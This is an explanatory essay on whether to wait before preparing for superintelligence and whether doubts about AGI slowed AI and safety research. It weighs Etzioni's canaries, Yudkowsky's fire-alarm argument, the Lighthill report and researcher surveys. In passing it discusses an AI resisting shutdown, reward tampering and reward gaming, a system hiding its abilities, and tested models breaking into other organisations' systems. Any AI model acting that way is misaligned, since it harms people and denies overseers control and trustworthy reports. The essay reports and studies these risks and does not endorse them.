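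## If superintelligence is unlikely soon, why not wait?

Even if a danger is worth preparing for, it may be better to prepare later. People who doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon often propose waiting to prepare until signs of it appear. They hope to gain option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. If no signs ever appear, they avoid unnecessary preparation, and if signs do appear, they can prepare for real systems instead of imagined ones. The plan fails if the signs come too late or if nobody recognises them.

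### The case for waiting

Early work on a distant technology can easily address the wrong problems, and this could happen to safety research done decades before superintelligence. *SSC Discussion*, an online thread about Scott Alexander's 2015 essay *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, quotes a comparison from his debate with readers on this point: if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

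Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers at Google and two Montreal universities add in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that unknowns multiply so quickly further into the future that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical. Governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so time spent on a remote danger leaves less for addressing harms such as mass surveillance and disinformation. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they oppose making it a global priority.

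The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, has proposed specific signs to wait for. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* reproduces his article in full and answers it point by point. Etzioni calls the signs "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. He names four:

- an AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does when she decides to practise parallel parking;
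- a car that drives itself as well as a human driver;
- an AI doctor that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues;
- an assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He rejects the full Turing test as a canary because he thinks human-level AI will already exist by the time a judge can't tell a machine from a person. If a canary collapses, he expects "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

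Some safety work would also happen along the way. *New article from Oren Etzioni* points out that nobody could widely deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors without solving limited versions of the safety problem. Those solutions might not carry over to AGI, however.

Richards and colleagues look for warning signs in the physical economy. Before AI could do without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and cable-laying, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. AI also could not kill people on a vast scale by itself unless somebody gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call these steps "checkpoints" and expect people to have time to intervene at each one.

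A mine that runs without human workers is easier to recognise than an AI that understands medicine, so these signs are harder to dispute than Etzioni's. But an AI that persuaded people to work for it could do great harm while it still needed them. Richards and colleagues reply that society should tackle the manipulation AI already makes possible. That is sensible, but it gives no warning of a far more persuasive system. They also count the growth of AI's energy supply and data centres as a checkpoint. Companies have built many large data centres since, and the essay doesn't specify how much building should count as a red flag or who should act on it.

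A 2026 essay in the magazine *Persuasion* made a legal case for waiting, arguing that one cannot ban what does not exist, but many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a human being. Lawmakers can act first if they can describe what they want to prevent. That is difficult for superintelligence, because a law would need a way to tell which systems it covers, and lawmakers have no example to examine.

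Astronomers recently dealt with a threat by waiting. In early 2025 they gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. An impact could have destroyed an area about 50 km across. Stephen Smartt, an astrophysicist at Oxford, thought the chance high enough to justify tracking the asteroid closely but not to "prepare for Armageddon". Further observations soon all but ruled out a collision, so a rushed programme to deflect the asteroid would have wasted money. Waiting worked because every measurement narrowed down the orbit and the possible impact was seven years away. AI researchers have no measurement that reliably moves their estimates for superintelligence towards 0% or 100%.

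### Would anyone recognise the signs?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no sign of AGI will convince everyone before AGI exists. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

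Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish held the students back more than uncertainty about the fire did. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expects plenty of evidence that AGI is coming, but no similar signal that would let people act on it without fear of looking foolish.

He also points out that inventors have failed to foresee their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fermi oversaw the first uranium chain reaction in 1942, three years after his 10% estimate. People who knew less than the inventors would have had even less warning. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the forecasts failed, and he grants that many people who called flight decades away were right when they said it.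 The cases show that an invention can seem remote to an expert two years before it happens, but not how often this occurs.

One reader of his essay illustrated the problem with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls, and just before the roll that succeeds, she should still expect to need 20 more. In the same way, if every year brings the same 5% chance of a decisive breakthrough, a good forecaster will predict an average wait of twenty years until the breakthrough happens. AI progress depends on more than luck, since test scores and spending rise visibly, but those trends help forecasters only if they know what level the trends have to reach.

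Impressive achievements are ambiguous too. Some people once thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated.

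He once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, a test of whether a machine can work out what a word such as "it" refers to. The best result at the time was 50–60%, and a few months later a paper reported about 70%.

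Yudkowsky concludes that people who struggle with a two-year forecast shouldn't be confident about a ten-year one. This goes a little too far, because someone can be unsure which small advances will come next and still have good reason to think a very large one won't. But that reason has to be an argument about the large advance itself, and the panel hadn't offered one.

Events since these essays appeared support Yudkowsky's main prediction. Millions of people now hold substantive conversations with chatbots, which was Etzioni's fourth canary. Richards and colleagues wrote that existing systems could pass the Turing test during a phone call, but still thought extinction by a superintelligent AI extremely unlikely. They may be right that the test reveals little, but Etzioni had thought that passing it would mean human-level AI had arrived, and other sceptics didn't take it that way.

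Yudkowsky was less accurate about what researchers would feel able to say. He expected even a prediction of AGI in ten years to stay embarrassing until the signs were blatant. Most researchers in the Cybernews poll expected AGI sooner than that or thought it already existed, so such views are no longer unusual. But the researchers still disagreed about a warning sign as basic as whether AGI had arrived.

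Better-chosen signs might reduce the disagreement. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes asking experts to identify milestones on the way to transformative AI and draw a joint diagram of how they depend on one another. A milestone that leads to many others is a good canary, or early warning sign. The diagram can't include a route that none of the experts has thought of, but it records their expectations in advance, which would make it harder for them to dismiss a milestone once it is reached. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that researchers who name a sign should also estimate how much warning it would give.

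### How much warning is enough?

In 2016 Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat.

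Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. They wrote that Etzioni's reasoning implies people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Ten of those 25 years have passed. Anyone who thought in 2016 that superintelligence was 25 years away and that making it safe would take 20 should have started that work by 2021.

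Russell argues more generally in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. The example shows that a distant date is not enough to justify waiting. But his asteroid is certain to hit unless someone deflects it, so the example doesn't establish how much to spend on a danger that may never come.

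Etzioni's plan needs a long interval between the warning sign and the danger. *Response to Oren Etzioni* points out that his canaries are supposed to show that superintelligence is "around the corner", which is hard to reconcile with having ample time afterwards. The two claims are compatible only if the preparations are quick. Off-switches and a list of prohibitions might be quick to prepare, but Russell doubts that an off-switch would work, because a superintelligent machine would foresee that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. The *Response* compares Etzioni's plan to refusing to fund a public health agency until a local outbreak begins to look like a pandemic.

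A two-stage example with invented units shows how much depends on the warning. Suppose preparing costs C = 10 and is worth B = 400 if superintelligence comes, which has a probability p of 5%. Preparing now is worth

pB − C = 0.05 × 400 − 10 = 10

Someone who waits spends the 10 units only if a sign appears. Let s be the chance that, if superintelligence is coming, the sign appears early enough to finish preparing. Waiting is then worth

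p × s × (B − C) = 0.05 × s × 390 = 19.5s

If the sign is certain to come in time, waiting is worth 19.5, which is 9.5 more than preparing now. That difference is the option value, and it comes from saving 10 units in the 95% of futures without superintelligence. Waiting beats preparing now only if s, the chance that the sign comes in time, is above 10/19.5, or about 51%.

| Probability of superintelligence | Value of preparing now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if s exceeds |
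|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 11.7s | 17% |
| 5% | 10 | 19.5s | 51% |
| 10% | 30 | 39s | 77% |
| 20% | 70 | 78s | 90% |
| 50% | 190 | 195s | 97% |

A person who is 95% sure of timely warning should wait whether she puts p, the probability of superintelligence, at 3% or 20%. A person who thinks the chance of timely warning is only 10% should prepare now in both cases. Within this range of p, they disagree about what to do because they disagree about the warning. The value of p matters more to someone in between. If she puts s, the chance of timely warning, at 60%, she should wait if p is 5% and prepare now if it is 10%.

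If p is below 2.5%, preparing now isn't worth the effort, so waiting is better whatever the value of s. This supports a commenter in *SSC Discussion*, who argued that someone who gives human-level AI less than a 1% chance before the year 3000 may reasonably not worry about it now. But if p is 1% and s is 50%, waiting is worth about 2 units only to someone who watches for the sign, which takes some effort. A sceptic who calls for waiting should therefore be willing to put a little effort into tests and monitoring.

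The example assumes that late preparation is as good as early preparation. If what people learn in the meantime raises the value of preparing after the sign from 400 to 600, waiting is better whenever s is above 34%. If they have to rush and achieve only half as much, waiting is worth at most 9.5, so preparing now is better even if the sign is certain to come. False alarms matter less. If the sign also appeared in half of the futures without superintelligence, s would have to exceed 76% for waiting to be better.

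Nobody has measured s. Etzioni evidently thinks it is high, as do Richards and colleagues, and Yudkowsky thinks it is close to zero, but none of them gives a figure. Readers who know only how likely each of them considers superintelligence can't tell which of them should want to wait.

### Work that is hard to do late

Waiting harms some kinds of preparation more than others. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, identifies five considerations about timing. Nearsightedness favours late work, since people see problems more clearly as the problems get closer. Course setting favours early work, because a research field is easier to steer before people commit to a direction. Self-improvement and growth also favour an early start, because newly trained or recruited researchers can contribute for years. So does serial depth, the number of steps that must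 be done in sequence. If a solution needs ten steps of two years each, it takes twenty years however many people join at the end.

Ord recommended more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, which ended in 2024. Applied to the two-stage example, his advice means splitting the preparation. Suppose 2 of the 10 units pay for early groundwork, and this raises the chance of finishing the rest after a sign from 40% to 80%. The value is then

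0.05 × 0.8 × (400 − 8) − 2 = 13.68

Preparing fully now is worth 10, and waiting without the groundwork is worth 7.8. Splitting the work beats both, even for someone who expects fairly poor warning.

The best time to work on safety also depends on how many other people will work on it. In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that, other things being equal, people should favour early work and risks that might arrive early, because more people will probably work on the later ones. Suppose superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving within five years, when 1,000 researchers will have worked on safety, and a 45% chance of arriving later, when 20,000 will have. If the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there, the expected value of joining is proportional to 5%/1,000 for the early case and 45%/20,000 for the later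 one. A new researcher therefore has more than twice as much reason to work on the early case, although it is only a ninth as likely. This advantage disappears if five years is too short to achieve anything.

The comparison with Turing's punch cards fits finished safeguards better than basic theory. Many AI systems learn by maximising a reward signal, and a capable enough system might tamper with the signal instead of doing its task. Researchers can study this problem without knowing in detail how a future system will work, provided it learns from rewards.

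Alexander favoured starting early but was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible. In the two-stage example, a 50% chance that the work is useless lowers the value of preparing fully now from 10 to 0. The case for postponing most of the spending because today's research may be useless is therefore stronger than the case for postponing all of it because superintelligence is unlikely soon.

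Some people who say "later" have no plan. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts Russell's scenario in which an advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply. If someone thought it was too early to prepare for such aliens, Yudkowsky would ask them for a schedule of what to do and when. When he was raising money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later. They may have cared less than the people who gave, so this doesn't prove that postponing is a habit. He suggests that anyone who means to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months making the best plan they can and then publish it.

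### Promises to act when a sign appears

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If a group chose a sign in advance and rehearsed its response, the sign might work even if it was somewhat arbitrary. AI companies have tried something similar with conditional commitments. A company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for that capability. It promises to stop training or releasing models that have the capability until the safeguards it has specified are in place.

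People can agree on such a promise without agreeing on how likely the capability is. Suppose a pause would cost a company 100 units. A director who gives the capability a 2% chance of appearing expects the promise to cost 2 units, so he may sign it to reassure the public. A colleague who gives it a 50% chance expects it to cost 50 units, but she may still sign because she thinks the pause could well prevent a disaster.

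The promise is hardest to keep when it is needed, because once the capability appears, the sceptical director faces the whole cost of 100 instead of an expected cost of 2. If competitors are about to reach the same capability, a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to them and do little to reduce the danger.

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, when it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This lets the company continue in a close race, when it has the strongest incentive to rush its safeguards. If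 every company adopted the same exception, only one with a significant lead would have to pause.

The change may be justified, because a pause by one company may achieve little while others continue, and a pledge that the company won't keep could mislead people who rely on it. The change is also only one example, and it involved a voluntary pledge, so it doesn't show that companies would abandon a commitment that the law enforced or that bound their competitors too.

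The possibility that companies break their promises weakens the case for waiting, because s has to include the chance that people act on the sign. If there is a 70% chance that a sign appears in time and a 60% chance that companies then keep their promises, s is 42%. That is below the 51% that waiting requires when superintelligence has a 5% probability.

Companies sometimes pause without having promised to. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, as it announced that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But that pause was a response to harm that had already happened. Someone who plans to wait for a sign of superintelligence needs companies to stop because of a test result, before anything has gone wrong.

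## Has disbelief held back research on AI and on its safety?

Cause and effect are easy to confuse when judging whether doubts about superintelligence have slowed research. Poor results can both lower a funder's expectations and lead the funder to cut a budget, so a sceptical report may have had little influence on a cut that followed it. Disbelief is to blame only if the doubts came before the poor results or went further than the results warranted.

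### The Lighthill report

In the late 1960s the most important centre of British AI research was Edinburgh, where Donald Michie ran the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. A large grant from the Science Research Council, which funded university science, had helped to establish the department. By the early 1970s, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the council was worried that British AI researchers weren't delivering what they had promised. Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, were also asking for expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion.

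Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which the council published with several replies, he sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, was mainly building robots that mimicked human abilities without doing any useful job. Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though less than people had hoped. He thought the work on robots had achieved even less and had no clear purpose. Since only that work connected the other two categories, he doubted that AI was a single field.

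Lighthill pointed to the combinatorial explosion as one technical obstacle. A program that solves problems by searching has to consider more possibilities with every step it looks ahead. If each step offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further. Lighthill concluded that this had cancelled out most of the progress faster computers should have brought to automatic theorem proving.

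The *Lighthill Report* had severe effects in Britain. Bushell recounts that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and a later introduction to the report describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme began in September 1982 and became part of the government's Alvey Programme for computing. This looks like a clear case of one sceptic holding back a country's research.

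But the council had doubts before Lighthill wrote anything. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from archives that it gave him early guidance on the direction of his supposedly independent report. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If he is right, Lighthill mainly supplied reasons for a decision that officials already favoured. They had other motives too. The computers were expensive, and Michie's colleagues were quarrelling over equipment and administrative duties.

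Lighthill's objection also went beyond the belief that machines would never become intelligent. Agar argues that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Someone who believed this could think a general-purpose robot possible and still refuse to fund one. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had joined the Edinburgh department, sided with Lighthill because he valued AI as a way of understanding the human mind, and he coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply.

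AI researchers had invited some of this scepticism with forecasts like Herbert Simon's. But Lighthill barely knew the field he was judging. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but cited no specific papers.

Later judgements are mixed as well. The computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973. In 1982, according to documents cited by Agar, he co-wrote a review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill replied that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because it let the university sideline Michie. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the cuts did fall hardest on one laboratory.

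People often blame the report for a worldwide "AI winter" between 1974 and 1980. Haigh doubts that this winter happened. American funding did become harder to get, but he attributes this to Congress, which was worried about the military's power over universities and in 1973 barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work with no direct military use. Meanwhile, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, when it included one in eleven ACM members. Membership doesn't measure funding, and the famous laboratories may have suffered while the rest of the field grew. Still, a loss of faith severe enough to stop AI research should also have stopped people from joining the group.

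### The winter that followed a boom

The slump of the late 1980s was much broader, and poor results clearly came first. The preceding boom was based on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known one, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into working configurations. DEC claimed that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But companies that bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this work, which few other companies could afford.

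The American military was disappointed too. Its research agency, DARPA, began a large computing programme in 1983, assuming that existing AI methods were ready for use and only needed better hardware. At the end of 1987 it abandoned the programme's main project, a self-driving vehicle. Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, had warned colleagues in 1984 that such failures could make AI funding impossible to get and lead everyone to rename their projects.

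Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. These databases also began as a bold idea that many people doubted, and university researchers founded companies to sell them, as they had with expert systems. The databases worked, customers found them useful, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Early disbelief didn't stop them, and expert systems failed despite early enthusiasm because customers didn't find them useful.

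Some of the disbelief was probably stronger than the evidence justified. DARPA's leaders shifted their computing budget from AI to high-speed numerical calculation even though the agency's speech recognition research had gone well. Budget cuts contributed to this, so it's hard to say how much of the shift was due to a loss of faith in AI. In South Korea, AI funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not universal.

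### Neural networks and the stigma on general intelligence

The best example of disbelief holding back AI concerns neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. Their main opponents were other AI researchers. Most leading ones preferred symbolic AI, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Patrick Winston's standard 1977 textbook didn't mention neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, writing that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success.

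Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe this as decades of neglect for reasons that turned out to be misguided, and attribute it partly to gatekeeping against unpopular ideas. Researchers who persisted often called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" instead of AI. We don't know how many years the neglect delayed progress. Neural networks need an enormous number of simple calculations, and their revival in the 2010s depended on chips that could do many of these at once, so even a well-funded group in 1985 would have had to wait for the chips.

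Most of the people who dismissed neural networks had very high hopes for AI, so they doubted a method rather than the possibility of intelligent machines. Disappointment with one method can also help others, as it did when symbolic AI fell short of their hopes. In Haigh's account of the slump, as summarised in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, AI became more pluralistic because a loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas.

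It became embarrassing for researchers to admit that they were aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the lunatic fringe. Even when DeepMind started in 2010, he said, people at conferences rolled their eyes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding at a time when AGI was far outside what respectable people discussed.

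Then laboratories founded on the belief that AGI was achievable took a risk that few others would. OpenAI, founded in 2015, trained a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable parameters in 2019 and one with 175 billion in 2020, because its researchers expected the same basic design to keep improving as it grew. They were right, to a degree that surprised most of the field. A company that considered AGI a fantasy would have had less reason to pay for such an experiment before anyone knew what the product would be.

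Other things mattered besides belief, however. The design that OpenAI enlarged, the transformer, came from Google researchers who were working on machine translation in 2017. Universities couldn't have afforded the experiment even if every professor had believed in AGI. And other people with similar ambitions spent heavily and failed. From 1983 Doug Lenat led Cyc, an attempt to give a computer enough everyday knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Haigh puts its resources at 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Cyc still exists, with 30 million rules, but it never achieved anything like Lenat's vision. If we looked only at OpenAI, we would overestimate how much research gains from believers.

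Doubts about scaling have remained common but have not stopped it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. The technology news site TechSpot reported that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked in companies. AI companies were spending billions on data centres at the time and continued to do so. When a few firms can fund the main line of research themselves, the opinion of most academics can do little to slow it.

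The survey also came out in March 2025, before a year and a half of rapid progress. About half of the researchers in the later Cybernews poll still thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The samples and questions differ, so the figures don't show whether opinion has changed. Neither survey measures disbelief in superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the vast investments in scaling but is also one of the best-known researchers warning about superintelligence.

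### Does believing in AGI make research worse?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the opposite complaint to Legg's. They think AI research suffers because too many people now treat AGI as its guiding aim, or "north star". They describe six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same term and assume they share a goal, when they mean different things by it.
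- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers present a choice about what society should want as a purely technical one.
- **Goal lottery:** a goal wins because of money, fashion or luck instead of merit.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a system being "general" to put off deciding what it is for.
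- **Normalised exclusion:** communities and other disciplines have no say in what researchers pursue.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's definitions of AGI as an example. The company's public definition refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but journalists reported in December 2024 that its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A tool that halved the cost of treating a rare disease might add almost nothing to those profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that researchers chase the top score on popular tests because this brings money and prestige, even when the scores are weak evidence of how a system performs in real use.

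They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more disciplines and affected communities in choosing them. They also want computing resources, for example, to be spread more evenly across different approaches. They accept that better definitions of AGI help, such as a proposal that divides progress into levels like those used for self-driving cars, but they don't think definitions would solve the problem. They argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the term "AGI" has become too tied up with hype for careful definitions to repair it.

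The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues for more variety in research and against AGI as a goal. The history of neural networks supports the argument for variety, since a field that had spread its money more evenly would have neglected them less. It doesn't so clearly support the argument against AGI as a goal, because companies that believed in AGI put the revived method to its most ambitious use, and researchers with modest, specific goals missed it. The paper doesn't compare the results of laboratories that pursue AGI with those of laboratories that don't.

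Its argument also doesn't depend on AGI being improbable. A person who expects AGI within five years could agree that it is a badly defined goal, and might be even more anxious for researchers to choose better ones. Van der Weij reports that 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. These respondents were stating a priority, and some of them may expect AGI to arrive anyway.

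### Do sceptical researchers oppose safety work?

Critics assume that researchers who think superintelligence is remote will neglect safety. Russell was an exception in Etzioni's 2016 survey, since he gave a distant date but was still worried. The survey doesn't show how many of the other 79 respondents shared his worry, because Etzioni asked them about dates but not about their concerns.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about both. He emailed about 1,090 people, mainly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and asked how far people agreed with nine statements:

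| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean, 1–5) | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

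If the same people answered every question, at least 19% thought both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (42% and 77% add up to 119%). The two views are compatible, because AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI. The industry group was the most inclined to call the risks overstated and the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. It had only about 18 people, so its averages are rough, but its answers don't suggest that doubting a catastrophe turns people against safety research.

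Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of people who knew that term well agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

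The influence could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a safety fellowship in Cambridge, and they both knew the terms and took the risks seriously. In a small experiment, Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and he couldn't show that any of the texts had an effect, so if unfamiliarity is the cause of disbelief, a few pages of reading don't seem to be enough to change it.

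The surveys by AI Impacts are much larger, and they asked about society's priorities as well as dates:

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Want society to prioritise AI safety research more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | just under half |
| 2022 | 2059 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected advanced AI hardly changed, but support for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points. Over the next year, the expected date moved 12 years earlier and support stayed the same. If researchers backed safety work mainly because they thought advanced AI was near, we would expect the two to move together. The evidence against that explanation is only suggestive, because each survey had different respondents and support could take time to respond to a change in the expected date. Researchers may have changed their minds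 because AI systems were already causing trouble, or because safety had become a more respectable subject. AI Impacts also defined safety research broadly enough to include making today's systems easier to understand, which a firm sceptic could support.

Outright dismissal of safety concerns seems to be rare, even among people trying to build AGI. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) identified 45 AGI projects and found only two that dismissed these concerns. Most of the projects were not active on safety, however. The people running them already believed in AGI enough to work on it, so more confidence that it would arrive would not have made them more active on safety.

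Researchers can also say in a survey that they support safety research without doing any themselves. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers were about safety. If 70% of researchers want more of this research and so few do it, disbelief can't be the only obstacle. Young researchers need publications and jobs, and companies have long offered more of both to people who make AI systems more capable.

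### "It will not happen" and "nothing useful can be done yet"

Roman Yampolskiy's list of sceptics' objections, which Field used to design his questions, includes three that people easily confuse: that superintelligence is impossible, that it is too far away, and that nobody can do useful safety research today. The first two are reasons to assign superintelligence a lower probability, at least in the near future. The third is a reason to think research can remove less of the risk, and a person who is certain that superintelligence will arrive in 2040 can still hold it.

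AI Impacts' 2016 survey suggests the third objection was the more important one at the time. The survey described Russell's argument that a highly capable AI might pursue the wrong goal and asked whether this was an important problem. About 70% called it at least moderately important, and only 11% said it wasn't a real problem. But 63% said working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, so at least a third of respondents must have held this view while also considering the problem important.

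A forecaster might change the mind of someone who thinks superintelligence is remote, but someone who thinks the research is premature needs to see an experiment that works, and in 2016 there were few. That June, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to supply some in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They used the example of a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it if its reward depended on seeing no mess.

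People can want to prevent these accidents without believing in superintelligence, and researchers can study them in simple simulations. Some sceptics had supported work of this kind for years. In 2008 AAAI commissioned a panel to examine the long-term future of AI, including the prospect that machines would surpass human intelligence in various ways. The panellists were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale, but they recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

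Disbelief is more likely to hold back research that would be useful only if AI became far more capable than people. Suppose a funder can choose between a method that stops today's chatbots from inventing facts and one that detects whether a superhuman system is deliberately hiding its abilities. The first is useful at any probability of superintelligence, but the second may be worth little to someone who puts that probability at 1% and a great deal to someone who puts it at 50%. When a survey question covers "safety research" as a whole, strong support could conceal neglect of the second kind.

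There is some indirect evidence for such neglect. In Field's sample, 58% of all respondents and 63% of academics knew nothing about scalable oversight or had only heard of it. 33% said the same about the alignment problem, the general challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. But respondents were often unfamiliar with technical ideas in machine learning too, and 41% had little or no knowledge of Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool. Researchers specialise, so not knowing a safety term needn't mean rejecting the idea behind it.

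### Could belief make the danger worse?

Some critics of AI safety argue that disbelief in superintelligence could make everyone safer. If the people who expect superintelligence are the ones who rush to build it, persuading more people to expect it could raise the risk.

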